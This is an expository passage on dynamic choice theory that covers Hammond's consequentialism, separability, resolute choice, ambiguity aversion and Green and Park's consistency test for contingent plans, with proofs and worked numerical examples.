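Separability requires the agent to choose between L and M as it would if that decision were the whole tree. Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer (2005), in *Are bygones bygones?*, define it as independence from history and from eventualities the agent can no longer reach. Dynamic consistency requires the agent's plan before the chance move to agree with its choice afterwards. Reduction of sequential choice requires the agent to choose among plans as it would choose among their results if offered those outright.

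Together these principles imply independence. If the agent prefers L to M when offered only those two, separability implies that it also chooses L when it reaches the same choice within a larger tree. Dynamic consistency implies that it plans to do so from the start, and reduction then implies that it prefers αL + (1 − α)N to αM + (1 − α)N. An agent with the Allais preferences must therefore violate at least one of the principles.

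All three follow from Hammond's consequentialism if we apply it to subtrees as well as whole trees. Stating them separately helps to locate disagreements. Hammond's own subtree condition is usually called dynamic consistency, but in Cubitt's terms it is closer to separability. *Rational Dynamic Choice and Expected Utility Theory* (Cubitt 1996) shows that the arguments for an ordering and for independence rest on different requirements on sequential choice, so someone can accept the first argument and reject the second.

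### Past risks and earlier resolutions

The economist Mark Machina rejected separability in 1989. He argued that a risk the agent has already borne can affect what it should do next, even if nothing came of the risk. In his example, a mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent about which child gets it, but would rather toss a coin than give it to either. She tosses a coin and Abigail wins. Benjamin objects that his mother still prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat, so she ought to toss again. She refuses, because he has already had his chance.

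The mother carries out her original plan, so she is dynamically consistent. But after the toss she doesn't act as she would if she were only now deciding what to do with the treat. Separability would require her to, and she would then have to keep tossing the coin forever.

Hammond generally replies to such cases by describing the consequences more fully. "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" differs from "Abigail gets the treat because her mother chose her", and once we distinguish them, the mother no longer violates his premises. He admits that consequentialism becomes a tautology if we can keep adding to the consequences without limit, and would like the debate to be about which consequences matter.

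This reply creates a problem for his own argument. The unrestricted domain lets us put any consequence at the end of any tree, and the proofs rely on that freedom. But a tree without a coin toss cannot end in "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss". The more history we include in the consequences, the fewer of the trees in Hammond's domain make sense, so his reply works best when the consequences need only a few extra details.

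The philosopher Edward McClennen also rejected separability, but for a different reason. His resolute agent chooses the best plan at the start and carries it out, even when it later prefers to do something else. The resolute version of Rhoda does this when she turns down a gamble that tempts her. Machina's mother, by contrast, has no temptation to resist, because the earlier toss has removed her wish to toss again.

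Hammond answers that an agent reaching the later decision has no reason to follow an earlier recommendation unless it cares about keeping its resolutions, in which case keeping them should be counted among the consequences. This is convincing for an agent that evaluates its options afresh at every node, but it begs the question against an agent that can bind itself just by adopting a plan, because that agent's behaviour in a subtree depends on what came before.

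### Agents that foresee their own changes

Consistent planning is a different approach, which the economist Robert Strotz introduced in the 1950s for agents whose tastes change. The agent predicts what it will do later and chooses the best plan that it will carry out. *Dynamic choice under ambiguity* (Siniscalchi, 2011) applies this to a ball drawn from an urn of 90 amber, blue and green balls, of which the agent knows only that 30 are amber. Suppose the agent judges each option by its lowest expected payoff over all the possible compositions of the urn. It can take a safe option now or wait to learn whether the drawn ball is green. If the ball isn't green, the agent then bets on amber or blue.

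| | Amber | Blue | Green | Lowest expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, then bet on blue | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Safe option | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Wait, then bet on amber | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |

Her favourite plan is to wait and bet on blue. But if she hears that the ball isn't green, the probability of amber is at least 1/3, while the probability of blue could be zero, so she will bet on amber. If she foresees this, she takes the safe option. In Cubitt's terms, she violates reduction of sequential choice, because she would have picked the plan to bet on blue if offered all three plans as binding commitments.

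Siniscalchi shows that an agent's initial preferences between whole trees reveal what she expects to do later. Theorists therefore don't need to describe a consistent planner as a series of "selves" playing a game against one another, as they often do. Suppose she is indifferent between waiting with both bets open and waiting with only the amber bet open, but would prefer waiting with only the blue bet open. Keeping the blue bet open alongside the amber one evidently has no value to her, because she expects to bet on amber.

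Critics mainly object that consistent planners sometimes refuse free information. Siniscalchi says they often call this paradoxical, and he cites Machina and the economists Larry Epstein and Michel Le Breton. He replies that such an agent refuses information only when doing so also limits her later options. If she expects to use one of those options in a way she now considers a mistake, she has a reason to give it up.

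Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2020), in *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity*, used a variant of Ellsberg's urn to find out which of these two principles people violate. Subjects chose both before and after receiving a signal. Most ambiguity-neutral subjects satisfied both principles. Most ambiguity-averse subjects violated at least one, and they were more likely to satisfy consequentialism than dynamic consistency. After a signal, ambiguity-averse people seem more inclined to start afresh than to follow McClennen's recommendation and stick to an earlier choice.

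### Which observations the agent expects

Epstein and Le Breton's *Dynamically Consistent Beliefs Must Be Bayesian* (1993) makes a general case against ambiguity aversion. Using axioms like Savage's but without P2, they showed that if an agent can update its preferences in a dynamically consistent way, a single probability measure must represent its beliefs. Because this conclusion concerns only beliefs, it allows unusual attitudes to known risks, such as those in the Allais gambles, which Hammond's premises exclude.

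Hill uses decision trees to answer critics of ambiguity aversion, arguing that the agent may not expect exactly the news they assume. If she thinks she may also learn nothing, she has to plan for two later decisions between the same two options, one with the news and one without it. If she would choose differently in each, whichever option she prefers beforehand will match one of those choices, so its conflict with the other isn't enough to show that she is dynamically inconsistent.

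Hill argues that dynamic consistency should apply to the agent's subjective tree, which contains the contingencies she herself envisages, rather than to the theorist's tree. He also uses the subjective tree to explain why someone might refuse information. In his analysis, an ambiguity-averse agent turns information down only if accepting it would compromise other information she expected to receive, so the information isn't really free.

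This defence does not cover every tree in Hammond's unrestricted domain. The domain includes trees in which the agent knows exactly what news to expect, and Hill himself rules out the Ellsberg preferences in those trees. If she has those preferences in other trees, her choices depend on the shape of the tree as well as on the feasible consequences. She can therefore be consistent in Hill's sense while violating Hammond's consequentialism.

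Hill's point means that before counting a reversal as evidence against an agent, a researcher has to check that the agent was planning for the observations in the researcher's tree.

### A rule for every tree, or a plan for one

Hammond's premises constrain a rule that covers every finite decision tree, and each step of his proofs relies on the freedom to choose which trees to consider. To rule out a cycle among three options, he can pair them in any trees he chooses. He derives independence using trees in which any lottery N can be attached to the branch where the agent has nothing to decide.

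A researcher who tests a contingent plan on one observation tree can't remove actions or change what the agent would receive on other branches. Even if the agent's tastes are state-independent, the plan doesn't include the choices between lotteries that Hammond uses to work out the agent's probabilities.

If an agent satisfies Hammond's premises and continuity, its plan on any finite observation tree is Bayes-rationalisable, because the function v supplies the products of probability and utility that the test requires. So if the assumptions of the basic setting hold, an agent whose plan fails the test violates at least one of these conditions. Passing the test doesn't show that the agent satisfies them all, because the agent might violate independence in a tree that the researcher never presents.

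## When a plan on a finite tree fits some prior and utility

Green and Park found a condition for testing whether one contingent plan on a finite tree fits some prior and utility function. The researcher only has to compare the choice at each history with the choices one observation later. Without this condition, the researcher could write down an unknown utility for every action in every state and check whether any numbers satisfy all the inequalities that the choices imply.

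### The condition

Write C(h) for the set of actions that the agent would choose at history h, including ties, and hy for the history that adds the observation y to h. A plan is consistent at h if

C(h) ≠ ∅, and ⋂ C(hy) is either ∅ or C(h),

where the intersection runs over every possible next observation y. Say that an action survives if the agent would choose it after every possible next observation. The condition then requires the agent to choose something now and, if any actions survive, to choose exactly those. If none survive, any non-empty choice is allowed. At the end of a finite tree there is nothing left to observe, so only the first requirement applies.

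Suppose an agent choosing among a, b and c will next observe a coin toss. It would choose a or b after heads, and a or c after tails. Only a would be chosen after both outcomes, so a consistent agent chooses a alone before the toss. Choosing b as well would be a mistake, because b is as good as a after heads but worse after tails. If the agent would choose a or b after heads and only c after tails, no option would be chosen after both outcomes, and the agent may choose any of the three beforehand.

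Green and Park build the condition from separate requirements. "Existence of an optimum" requires C(h) to be nonempty. "Dominance-inclusiveness" requires the agent to choose every surviving action now. "Dominance-restrictiveness" requires it to reject every other action now, if at least one action survives. The last two resemble the weak and strict forms of the businessman's rule, but they apply only when the agent would choose the same action in every case. Savage's rule also covers two actions when the agent prefers some other action to both.

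If the agent never has ties, the condition reduces to one-step consistency, which requires that if the agent would choose the same action after every possible next observation, it chooses that action now. Borhani and Green call this immediate-strict-dominance consistency. Dominance-restrictiveness needs no separate check here, because an agent that chooses only one action has already rejected the others.

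The condition directly relates only choices one observation apart, but it also restricts choices further apart. If the agent would choose a after all four results of two tosses, consistency requires it to choose a after either result of the first toss, and therefore at the start. The same backward reasoning works from any set of later histories, as long as the agent is certain to pass through exactly one of them.

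The condition has to cover all the possible next observations together. Green states it for a history that splits in two, which is enough if every observation answers a yes-or-no question. But if the newspaper could announce any of three operas, no prior and utility fit the plan of someone who would go out now but stay at home whichever title it announced. Her plan still satisfies Green's wording, because no two titles exhaust the possibilities.

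### Why a plan that fits must be consistent

Let the weighted value w(a, h) be the sum of p(s) · u(a, s) over the states that begin with h. It equals p(h) times the conditional expected utility of a at h. Since p(h) is the same for every action, the actions with the highest weighted value also have the highest conditional expected utility.

Every state that begins with h also begins with exactly one of the histories hy, so

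w(a, h) = Σ w(a, hy),

where the sum runs over the next observations. Dividing by p(h) gives the law of iterated expectation, under which expected utility now is the average of the expected utilities after the next observation, weighted by how likely each observation is.

Suppose some prior and utility fit the plan and a survives. For any other action b, w(a, hy) is at least w(b, hy) after every observation y. Adding these inequalities shows that w(a, h) is at least w(b, h), so the agent chooses a now. If the agent would reject b after some observation, that inequality is strict, so the sum is strict too and the agent rejects b now. C(h) cannot be empty, because a finite list of actions always has at least one with the highest value.

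### Why a consistent plan must fit

The converse requires constructing a utility function from a list of choices alone. Green and Park work forward through the tree. They give the actions chosen at the start an expected utility of 0 and the others −1, then assign values after each observation that average to the expected utilities already set. The proof below reconstructs their method for a finite tree. It uses weighted values in place of expected utilities, so the prior isn't needed until the end.

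Give each action a shortfall d(a, h), the amount by which its weighted value at h falls below that of the best action. The shortfall must be zero if the agent chooses the action at h and positive if it doesn't. If M(h) is the best weighted value at h, then w(a, h) = M(h) − d(a, h). The rule that weighted values add up becomes

Σ d(a, hy) = d(a, h) + e(h), where e(h) = Σ M(hy) − M(h).

For each action, the shortfalls after the next observation must therefore add up to the present shortfall plus an extra amount e(h), which is the same for every action.

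This extra amount, e(h), measures the value of information. The agent gets M(h) by taking the best action now, and Σ M(hy) by waiting for the observation and then taking the best action. If some action survives, waiting gains nothing, so e(h) is zero. If none survives, e(h) is positive, because every action the agent could take now is inferior after at least one observation.

We can now construct the shortfalls in order:

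1. At the start of the tree, give each chosen action a shortfall of 0 and every other action a shortfall of 1.
2. At each history h that has successors, set e(h) to 0 if some action survives and to 1 if none does. Any other positive number would do in place of 1.
3. For each action, divide the total d(a, h) + e(h) equally among the next histories at which the agent would reject that action. Give the action a shortfall of 0 at the others.
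4. Repeat until the tree ends.

Consistency prevents the two ways step 3 could fail. In one, an action has a positive total but there is no next history at which the agent rejects it. In the other, the agent rejects an action somewhere although its total is zero.

- If some action survives, the surviving actions are exactly those in C(h). Their totals are zero, and they need no shortfall anywhere. Every other action has a positive total, and the agent rejects it after at least one observation.
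- If no action survives, every total is at least 1, and the agent rejects every action after at least one observation.

So each shortfall is zero exactly where the agent chooses the action. On a finite tree, each state s is a complete history. Take any full-support prior p and set

u(a, s) = −d(a, s) / p(s).

We can check that this works by adding up the weighted values backwards from the end of the tree. At any history h, the weighted value of a is −d(a, h) minus the extra amounts at h and at later histories that begin with h. Those extra amounts are the same for every action, so the best actions at h are the ones with zero shortfall. These are the actions in C(h), which is non-empty. The plan is therefore Bayes-rationalisable.

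The proof assigns utilities at the endpoints of the tree, so it does not directly apply when observations never end, and Green and Park's claim for that case is false. The proof also requires that the next histories not overlap, because otherwise the weighted values would not add up. Borhani and Green show that without a tree, one-step consistency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a plan to fit some prior and utility.

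Borhani and Green describe the 1996 journal article as unreadable because the publisher disregarded the authors' corrections. For the original proof, they recommend the preprint that Green and Park (1995) issued in the working paper *Three Contributions to the Theory of Decision Under Uncertainty*.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent would choose a before a coin toss, b after heads and c after tails. No action survives, so the plan is consistent. These weighted values fit it:

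| | Heads | Tails | Before the toss (sum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| c | −2 | 1 | −1 |

b has the highest value after heads, c after tails and a before the toss. We get these numbers from the construction by using an extra amount of 2 and then adding 1 to every value after heads or tails.

We turn weighted values into utilities by dividing each column by the probability of its outcome. Here are the results for a prior that gives heads and tails 0.5 each, and for one that gives heads 0.9 and tails 0.1.

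| | Heads (0.5) | Tails (0.5) | Heads (0.9) | Tails (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 2 | −4 | 1.11 | −20 |
| c | −4 | 2 | −2.22 | 10 |

Under either prior, a has an expected utility of 0 before the toss, and each of the others has −1. An agent that thinks the coin is fair can therefore have the same plan as one that is 90% sure of heads but cares much more about what it does if the coin lands tails.

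A second toss shows how the construction continues. After heads on the first toss, let the agent choose b if the second is heads and a if it is tails. After tails on the first toss, let it choose c either way. The shortfalls are:

| History | Choice | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | a | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Heads | b | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Tails | c | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Heads, heads | b | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Heads, tails | a | 0 | 1 | 2 |
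| Tails, heads | c | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Tails, tails | c | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

If the first toss is heads, no action survives the second toss. With an extra amount of 1, the totals are 2 for a, 1 for b and 4 for c. The agent rejects a only if the second toss is heads, so all of a's total goes to heads. It rejects b only if the second toss is tails, so all of b's total goes to tails. c's total is split between heads and tails. If the first toss is tails, c survives and the extra amount is 0, so the shortfalls for a and b are halved.

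If the agent had chosen b after the first tails, the construction would have failed. Since c survives, the extra amount would have to be 0, but c would have a positive shortfall to pass on and no later history at which the agent rejects c.

### Which beliefs and preferences the plan reveals

The construction works with any full-support prior, so no plan on a finite tree can narrow down the agent's beliefs. Limiting the size of the utilities would not help, because we can multiply them all by the same small positive number without changing any choice. The researcher needs independent information about the utilities. Suppose we know that a is worth 0, and that b and c are bets worth 2 if they win and −4 if they lose, with b winning on heads and c on tails. An agent that chooses only a before the toss must then give heads a probability between 1/3 and 2/3, because it would choose b above 2/3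 and c below 1/3.

The plan doesn't determine the weighted values either. If we use an extra amount of 1 instead of 2 in the example with one toss, the values for a, b and c become −0.5, 0 and −2 after heads, and −0.5, −2 and 0 after tails. These values fit the plan equally well, but they are not the earlier numbers on a different scale. After heads, a was one third of the way down from b to c, and now it is one quarter. Borhani and Green note that when a researcher knows an agent's complete preferences over acts, representation theorems with state-dependent utility determine these values, apart from the zero point and unit. A contingent plan contains too little information for that.

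We can still infer from the plan how the agent ranks actions it doesn't choose, if we assume that the agent is Bayesian. In the example, b is better than a after heads but worse before the toss, so b must be worse than a after tails. By the same reasoning, c must be worse than a after heads. Every prior and utility that fit the plan therefore give the order b, a, c after heads and c, a, b after tails. The person who stays at home for now, but would go to the opera for *Tosca* and to the concert for *Fidelio*, has a plan with the same structure. If she is Bayesian, then after reading "*Tosca*" she prefers staying at home to going to the concert, although she never said so.

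These unstated rankings matter because the theorem holds for plans but not for complete rankings. In Borhani and Green's version of their condition for rankings, an agent that would strictly prefer one action to another after every possible next observation must strictly prefer it now. They show that any plan with one-step consistency comes from some set of rankings that satisfies this condition. Their proof ranks the chosen action first at each history and all the others as tied.

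In the coin example, no prior and utility could produce those tied rankings. In them, b ties with a after tails and beats a after heads, so b would also have to beat a before the toss. The plan still fits some prior and utility, because the researcher can rank the rejected actions differently. If the researcher had asked for a complete ranking at each history and the agent had reported these ties, checking one step at a time would have missed the conflict.

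### Deriving the condition from Hammond's premises

Green and Park's condition is not stated in terms of consequences, but it follows from Hammond's premises if we treat "taking action *a* in state *s*" as a consequence. Hammond's framework permits this because it allows different states to have different possible consequences. The derivation relies on the fact that taking action *a* later, whatever the next observation is, has the same consequences as taking it now.

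Take two actions and a coin toss. In these trees, a dot is a decision and the square is the toss.

```
Tree 1   □──┬── heads ── ●──┬── a
            │               └── b
            └── tails ── ●──┬── a
                            └── b

Tree 2   ●──┬── decide now ── ●──┬── a
            │                    └── b
            ├── commit to a if heads, b if tails
            └── commit to b if heads, a if tails
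```

Both trees have the same four possible results: a on both heads and tails, b on both, a on heads and b on tails, or b on heads and a on tails. Suppose the agent would choose only a after either heads or tails. The argument has three steps.

1. By subtree consistency, the agent makes those same choices in Tree 1. Its choice set there contains only "a in either case".
2. The feasible sets are the same, so by consequentialism Tree 2 has the same choice set. The agent can get "a in either case" in Tree 2 only by deciding now and taking a. It must therefore accept "decide now" and, having done so, accept a and reject b.
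3. By subtree consistency again, it would choose a and reject b if deciding now were the whole problem.

This is one-step consistency. With more actions and observations, Tree 2 needs a branch for each mixed plan whose result differs from that of every single action. The argument then also covers ties. The results that the agent accepts in Tree 1 include "a in every case" exactly when a survives. If any actions survive, the agent must therefore accept exactly those actions when it decides now. If none survives, it never accepts the "decide now" branch in Tree 2, and the argument doesn't determine what it would do there.

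This derivation and the finite theorem together show that Hammond's premises make a plan on a finite tree Bayes-rationalisable, even without continuity. No utility function represents all the preferences of the doctor who always puts the risk of death first, but her plan for a finite list of treatments and a finite tree of test results still fits some prior and utility.

Hammond's premises also imply nothing about a single plan of this kind beyond Green and Park's condition. Any plan that satisfies the condition fits some full-support prior and utility, and an agent that maximises expected utility with that prior and utility satisfies the premises in every tree. A researcher who sees only this plan therefore can't learn anything more about whether the agent satisfies the premises by checking it further.

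### Deriving it from Savage's principle

Suppose the agent has complete and transitive preferences over acts, satisfies P2 and is dynamically consistent, so that its choice after each observation matches the preference it already has given that observation. If a survives, a is at least as good as b given each observation, and Savage's theorem for finite partitions implies that a is at least as good now, which is dominance-inclusiveness. If the agent would also reject b after some observation, and considers no observation virtually impossible, then a is strictly better now, which is dominance-restrictiveness.

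Decomposability, a condition weaker than P2 that Grant and colleagues study, is enough for dominance-inclusiveness if the agent judges each later switch from a to b while keeping the rest of its plan fixed. They also show that under decomposability, every plan that is dynamically consistent in their sense is optimal by the agent's initial preferences over acts.

### What each condition assumes

The conditions apply to different kinds of behaviour, and each requires something that the others do not.

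| Condition | What it restricts | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| P2 | Preferences at one time | Preferences over all acts, including mixtures the agent will never be offered |
| Hammond's premises | Behaviour in every finite decision tree | The same results from any two trees with the same feasible consequences |
| Dynamic consistency, in Cubitt's sense | The match between a plan and later choices | A plan that the agent forms in advance |
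| Green and Park's consistency | Choices at the histories of one observation tree | The same list of actions at every history |

One-step consistency compares "a now" with "a later", so a has to be available at both times and mean the same thing. If the opera sells out while the opera-goer is waiting for the newspaper, her choice to stay at home afterwards doesn't conflict with her earlier choice to go. P2 and Hammond's premises still apply when options disappear, because neither requires the agent to have the same options at every point.

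Dynamic consistency is also easy to confuse with Green and Park's condition, partly because they call their record of choices a "plan". This plan doesn't include what the agent intends to do later. Someone who would go to the opera now, but would stay at home after reading either title in the paper, may expect to stay at home once she reads it. If she then stays at home, she has done what she intended, but her choices still violate one-step consistency.

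Conversely, someone can be dynamically inconsistent even though her choices fit a prior and utility. She might intend to go out whatever the paper says, then change her mind on reading "*Fidelio*". Her choices are to go out now, go out for *Tosca* and stay at home for *Fidelio*, which fit a prior and utility.

When a plan violates one-step consistency, a researcher can learn more by asking the agent what it would commit to before the next observation. Suppose the agent would choose b now but a after either result of the toss. If it would commit to a for both results, it carries out its intentions but treats "a whatever happens" differently from "a now", contrary to Hammond's consequentialism. If it would commit to b for at least one result, it is dynamically inconsistent, because it would choose a after that result if it were free to.

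## How much the condition can rule out

Every Bayesian satisfies Green and Park's condition, but an agent can also satisfy it without having any probabilities. How much a researcher learns when an agent satisfies the condition therefore depends on which other ways of choosing would violate it.

### Choosing by the worst case

A minimax agent finds the largest loss each action could bring in any state that is still possible, then picks the action for which that loss is smallest. The loss can be the negative of utility. It can also be regret, which is how far an action's utility in a state falls short of the best utility available there.

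The opera-goer values going out at 10 if the opera is *Tosca* and 0 if it is *Fidelio*, and staying at home at 4 either way.

| | Lowest utility | Regret under *Tosca* | Regret under *Fidelio* | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the opera | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Stay at home | 4 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Before the paper arrives, she chooses to stay at home if she minimises her largest loss, and to go out if she minimises her largest regret. Once she has read the title, she goes to *Tosca* but stays at home for *Fidelio* under either rule, and both plans satisfy the condition.

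Green and Park prove that every minimax plan without ties satisfies the condition. Suppose the agent would choose *a* after every possible next observation, and consider the observation after which *a*'s worst-case loss is greatest. That loss is also *a*'s worst-case loss now. After the same observation, any other action *b* has a larger worst-case loss, so *b*'s worst-case loss now is also larger than *a*'s, and the agent chooses *a* now. The argument also applies to minimax regret because the list of actions never changes, so an action's regret in each state stays fixed.

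Ties can show that a minimax agent is not Bayesian. Suppose going out and staying in both bring a loss of 5 under *Tosca*, but losses of 1 and 3, respectively, under *Fidelio*. She is indifferent after reading "*Tosca*" and goes out after reading "*Fidelio*". Before the paper arrives, she is also indifferent, because the worst case is 5 for both actions. A Bayesian would strictly prefer going out, because it is never worse and might be better.

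This result is consistent with the earlier example of the bettor who judged bets on an urn by their worst-case expected payoff and failed the test, because she considered the worst composition of the urn, not the worst colour of ball. An urn with few black balls has many yellow ones, so before any news a bet on "black or yellow" has a two-thirds chance of winning whatever the composition. Once she hears that the ball isn't yellow, the yellow balls no longer make up for a shortage of black ones, and she values the bet much less. A minimax agent never relies on one state to make up for another, so news can't upset its reasoning in this way.

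### Weighted utility

Green and Park also examine weighted utility, which the economist Chew Soo Hong proposed in 1983 as a small departure from expected utility that could accommodate the Allais preferences. Each utility level receives a positive weight φ, and the value of action a at history h is

W(a | h) = Σ p(s) · φ(u(a, s)) · u(a, s) / Σ p(s) · φ(u(a, s)),

where both sums run over the states that begin with h. If φ is constant, this is conditional expected utility.

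In their example, two operas are equally likely. The weights are 1 for utilities 1 and 4, and 4 for utilities 2 and 3.

| | First opera | Second opera | Value before the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the opera | 1 | 3 | (1·1 + 4·3) / (1 + 4) = 13/5 |
| Stay at home | 2 | 4 | (4·2 + 1·4) / (4 + 1) = 12/5 |

She therefore sets out for the opera. After reading the paper, she knows the state, so the weights cancel. She then compares 1 with 2 or 3 with 4, and stays at home either way. This conflict, the same as in the original opera example, arises because the weights act like probabilities that change with the action. The second opera gets 80% of the weight when she evaluates going out, but only 20% when she evaluates staying in. Green and Park note that any weighted utility function close enough to this one gives the same reversal.

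The example does limited damage to weighted utility. Staying at home is better under both operas, and a defender of the theory could exclude weights that lead someone to choose an action that is worse in every state. But the Allais preferences cause violations even without such weights. Someone with these preferences chooses Gamble 1 over Gamble 2, and Gamble 4 over Gamble 3. Suppose she will hear whether the winning ticket is among the first eleven. If it is, both pairs offer the same choice between a certain $500,000 and a ten-in-eleven chance of $2,500,000.

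- If she would then take the certain money, offer her Gambles 3 and 4, with an extra dollar on Gamble 3 if the winning ticket is one of the other 89. She chooses Gamble 4 beforehand, because a dollar is too little to change her mind, but switches to Gamble 3 whatever she hears.
- If she would take the chance, offer her Gambles 1 and 2, with the extra dollar on Gamble 2. She chooses Gamble 1 beforehand and switches to Gamble 2 whatever she hears.

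If she would be indifferent, either pair works. So anyone with the Allais preferences who evaluates the options afresh after the news fails on at least one of these two small trees. Rhoda fails on the second, because her attitude to risk leads her to gamble once she hears that the ticket is among the first eleven.

### Agents that keep to their plans

The urn bettor also fails because she evaluates the bets afresh. If she instead chose a complete plan in advance and carried it out, she would no longer switch bets after every possible announcement, because her best plans all keep the bet on "black or yellow" if the ball isn't yellow.

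Bade (2016), in the unfinished draft *Dynamic Semi-Consistency*, claims that if an agent follows through with every plan it considers optimal at the outset, including plans that depend on a coin toss, its behaviour looks like that of an expected-utility maximiser. The claim covers agents that dislike ambiguity, like it or are indifferent to it.

If an agent prefers any plan that gives it more utility in every state, it never picks a plan that some random mixture of other plans would beat in every state. By the Wald–Pearce lemma, a standard result, a plan that no mixture beats in this way maximises expected utility for some probabilities of the states. An observer can therefore attribute those probabilities to the agent, even if it did not use any.

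The connection with one-step consistency is simple on a tree with one observation. Suppose the agent's only optimal plan is to take action *a* whatever it observes, and it regards this plan as equivalent to taking *a* now. Then it will take *a* now.

Following through with every optimal plan is a demanding requirement, as Bade shows with an urn of ten red and black balls in unknown proportion. A bet on either colour pays 1 if it wins. A third option pays slightly less than 1 with a known probability of one half. Someone who dislikes ambiguity may prefer the third option to either bet. But she could toss a fair coin and bet on black if it lands heads and red if it lands tails, which gives her an even chance of the full prize whatever the urn contains. If the coin lands heads, this plan requires her to accept the bet on black, which she had ranked below the third option, even though the coin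 has told her nothing about the urn.

Bade calls an agent semi-consistent if it carries out its best plans that don't involve randomising and doesn't let an irrelevant coin toss change its preferences. Such agents can behave differently from Bayesians. A researcher looking for ambiguity aversion is therefore more likely to find it in agents that re-evaluate their options, or in problems where randomising would help.

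### Choosing at random

The condition's power against an agent that chooses at random is easy to calculate. Suppose the agent picks one of k actions at each history, with equal probabilities and independently of its other picks, and that every history except the final ones has m possible next observations. A violation at a history requires two things:

1. All m later choices agree. There are k actions they could agree on, so the probability is k · (1/k)^m.
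2. The present choice is a different action. The probability of this is (k − 1)/k.

Multiplying these gives a violation probability of (k − 1)/k^m at each branching history. With two actions and two observations, this is 1/4. In the small opera tree, two of the eight plans fail: "opera now, home after either title" and "home now, opera after either title".

For a larger tree, we want the probability that no branching history has a violation. The checks at neighbouring histories share choices, so it isn't obvious that we can multiply their probabilities. We can, because random choice treats all actions alike. Learning that the part of the tree after some observation passes doesn't make any action more likely at the start of that part. If the tree has N branching histories, a random plan passes with probability

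[1 − (k − 1)/k^m]^N.

A tree with two actions and three rounds of two-way observations has 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 branching histories. A random plan passes with probability (3/4)^7, or about 13% (4,374 of the 32,768 possible plans). With four actions and four possible observations per round, there are 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 branching histories, but the chance of a violation at each is only 3/256, so about 78% of random plans pass.

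| Actions | Observations per round | Rounds | Branching histories | Random plans that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 13% |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 23% |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 21 | 78% |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 341 | 2% |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 63 | about 2 in a million |

The test is weak when each observation has many possible values, because the later choices rarely all agree by chance. An experimenter can make it much stronger by revealing the same information in smaller pieces. The third and last rows of the table both end in 64 final histories, but the last row splits each four-way observation into two yes-or-no observations. The agent then has to make 127 choices instead of 85, and the pass rate falls from 78% to almost zero.

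Random choice is easy to rule out, though. An agent that ignores all evidence and always takes the same action passes on every tree, as it should, since a Bayesian might prefer that action in every state.

The test can also reject an agent that is almost Bayesian. Suppose an agent means to choose the same action at every history, but at each one has a 5% chance of mistakenly choosing the only other action. On the tree with seven branching histories, her recorded plan fails the test about 29% of the time. A single slip causes a violation unless it occurs at a final history. An experimenter should put the same question to the agent several times before treating one reversal as evidence that she is not Bayesian.

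### Asking for probabilities

A researcher who also sets the payoffs can often measure the agent's prior, which a contingent plan alone can't reveal. The researcher offers the opera-goer a choice between a fixed sum and a ticket that pays $1 if the opera is *Tosca*, then varies the sum. If a dollar is worth the same to her under either opera, the sum in dollars at which she switches is her probability for *Tosca*.

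A Bayesian's present probability for an event E is the average of her possible later probabilities:

P(E | h) = Σ P(hy | h) · P(E | hy),

where the sum runs over the next observations y, and P(hy | h) is the probability that she now gives to observing y. Cripps, in *Divisible Updating*, calls this the martingale property. If she gives *Tosca* a probability of 0.6 now, she can't expect to give it 0.7 after every possible observation, because any average of 0.7s is 0.7.

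This is a numerical example of one-step inconsistency. If offered a choice between the ticket and 65 cents, she would take the money now but the ticket after any observation. Her choices between the opera and staying at home might not reveal the inconsistency, since she could prefer the opera at both 0.6 and 0.7.

If the researcher doesn't know how likely she considers each observation, the averaging rule only requires her present probability to lie strictly between her lowest and highest later ones, or to equal them all. For example, she can move from 0.6 to either 0.5 or 0.9, which implies that she gave the observation leading to 0.5 a probability of 0.75. This check works even if a dollar is worth more to her under one opera than the other. In that case, her switching points combine her probabilities with the value of money, but for small bets they still behave like a Bayesian's probabilities.

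With three or more possible operas, checking each probability separately isn't enough. Suppose she gives *Tosca*, *Fidelio* and *Carmen* probabilities of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25. After one report they would be 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and after the other 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. Each current probability lies between its later values, but she would consider *Fidelio* and *Carmen* equally likely after either report, so she should consider them equally likely now.

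Someone's updated beliefs can average exactly to her prior even if she misjudges the strength of the evidence. Suppose a friend names the right opera 80% of the time, whichever it is. If her prior probability for *Tosca* is 0.6, Bayes' rule raises it to about 0.86 when the friend says "*Tosca*" and lowers it to about 0.27 when the friend says "*Fidelio*". If she moves only to 0.75 and 0.41, the average is still 0.6, because the friend will say "*Tosca*" 56% of the time. She has updated as if the friend were right about 70% of the time when the opera is *Tosca* and 65% when it is *Fidelio*.

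*Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) shows that whether she counts as Bayesian depends on whether the test takes the friend's reliability as given. If we infer the reliability from her own preferences, we can only show that she is Bayesian given some view of the friend's reliability. If we fix it objectively, her later probabilities have to match the ones we calculate.

Cripps suggests another way to expose her mistake. He shows that an updating rule is Bayesian if it has the martingale property and gives the same result however the evidence is divided. A rule that has the martingale property but consistently reacts too little must therefore give a different result when the same evidence arrives in parts.

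### Evidence that the subject imagines

Someone who moves from 0.6 to 0.7 after every observation violates the averaging rule only if she thought no other observation was possible. Suppose she assigned probability 1/7 to an announcement that would rule out *Tosca*. Her expected later probability is then 6/7 · 0.7 + 1/7 · 0 = 0.6. If the announcement never comes, we see only her moves up to 0.7.

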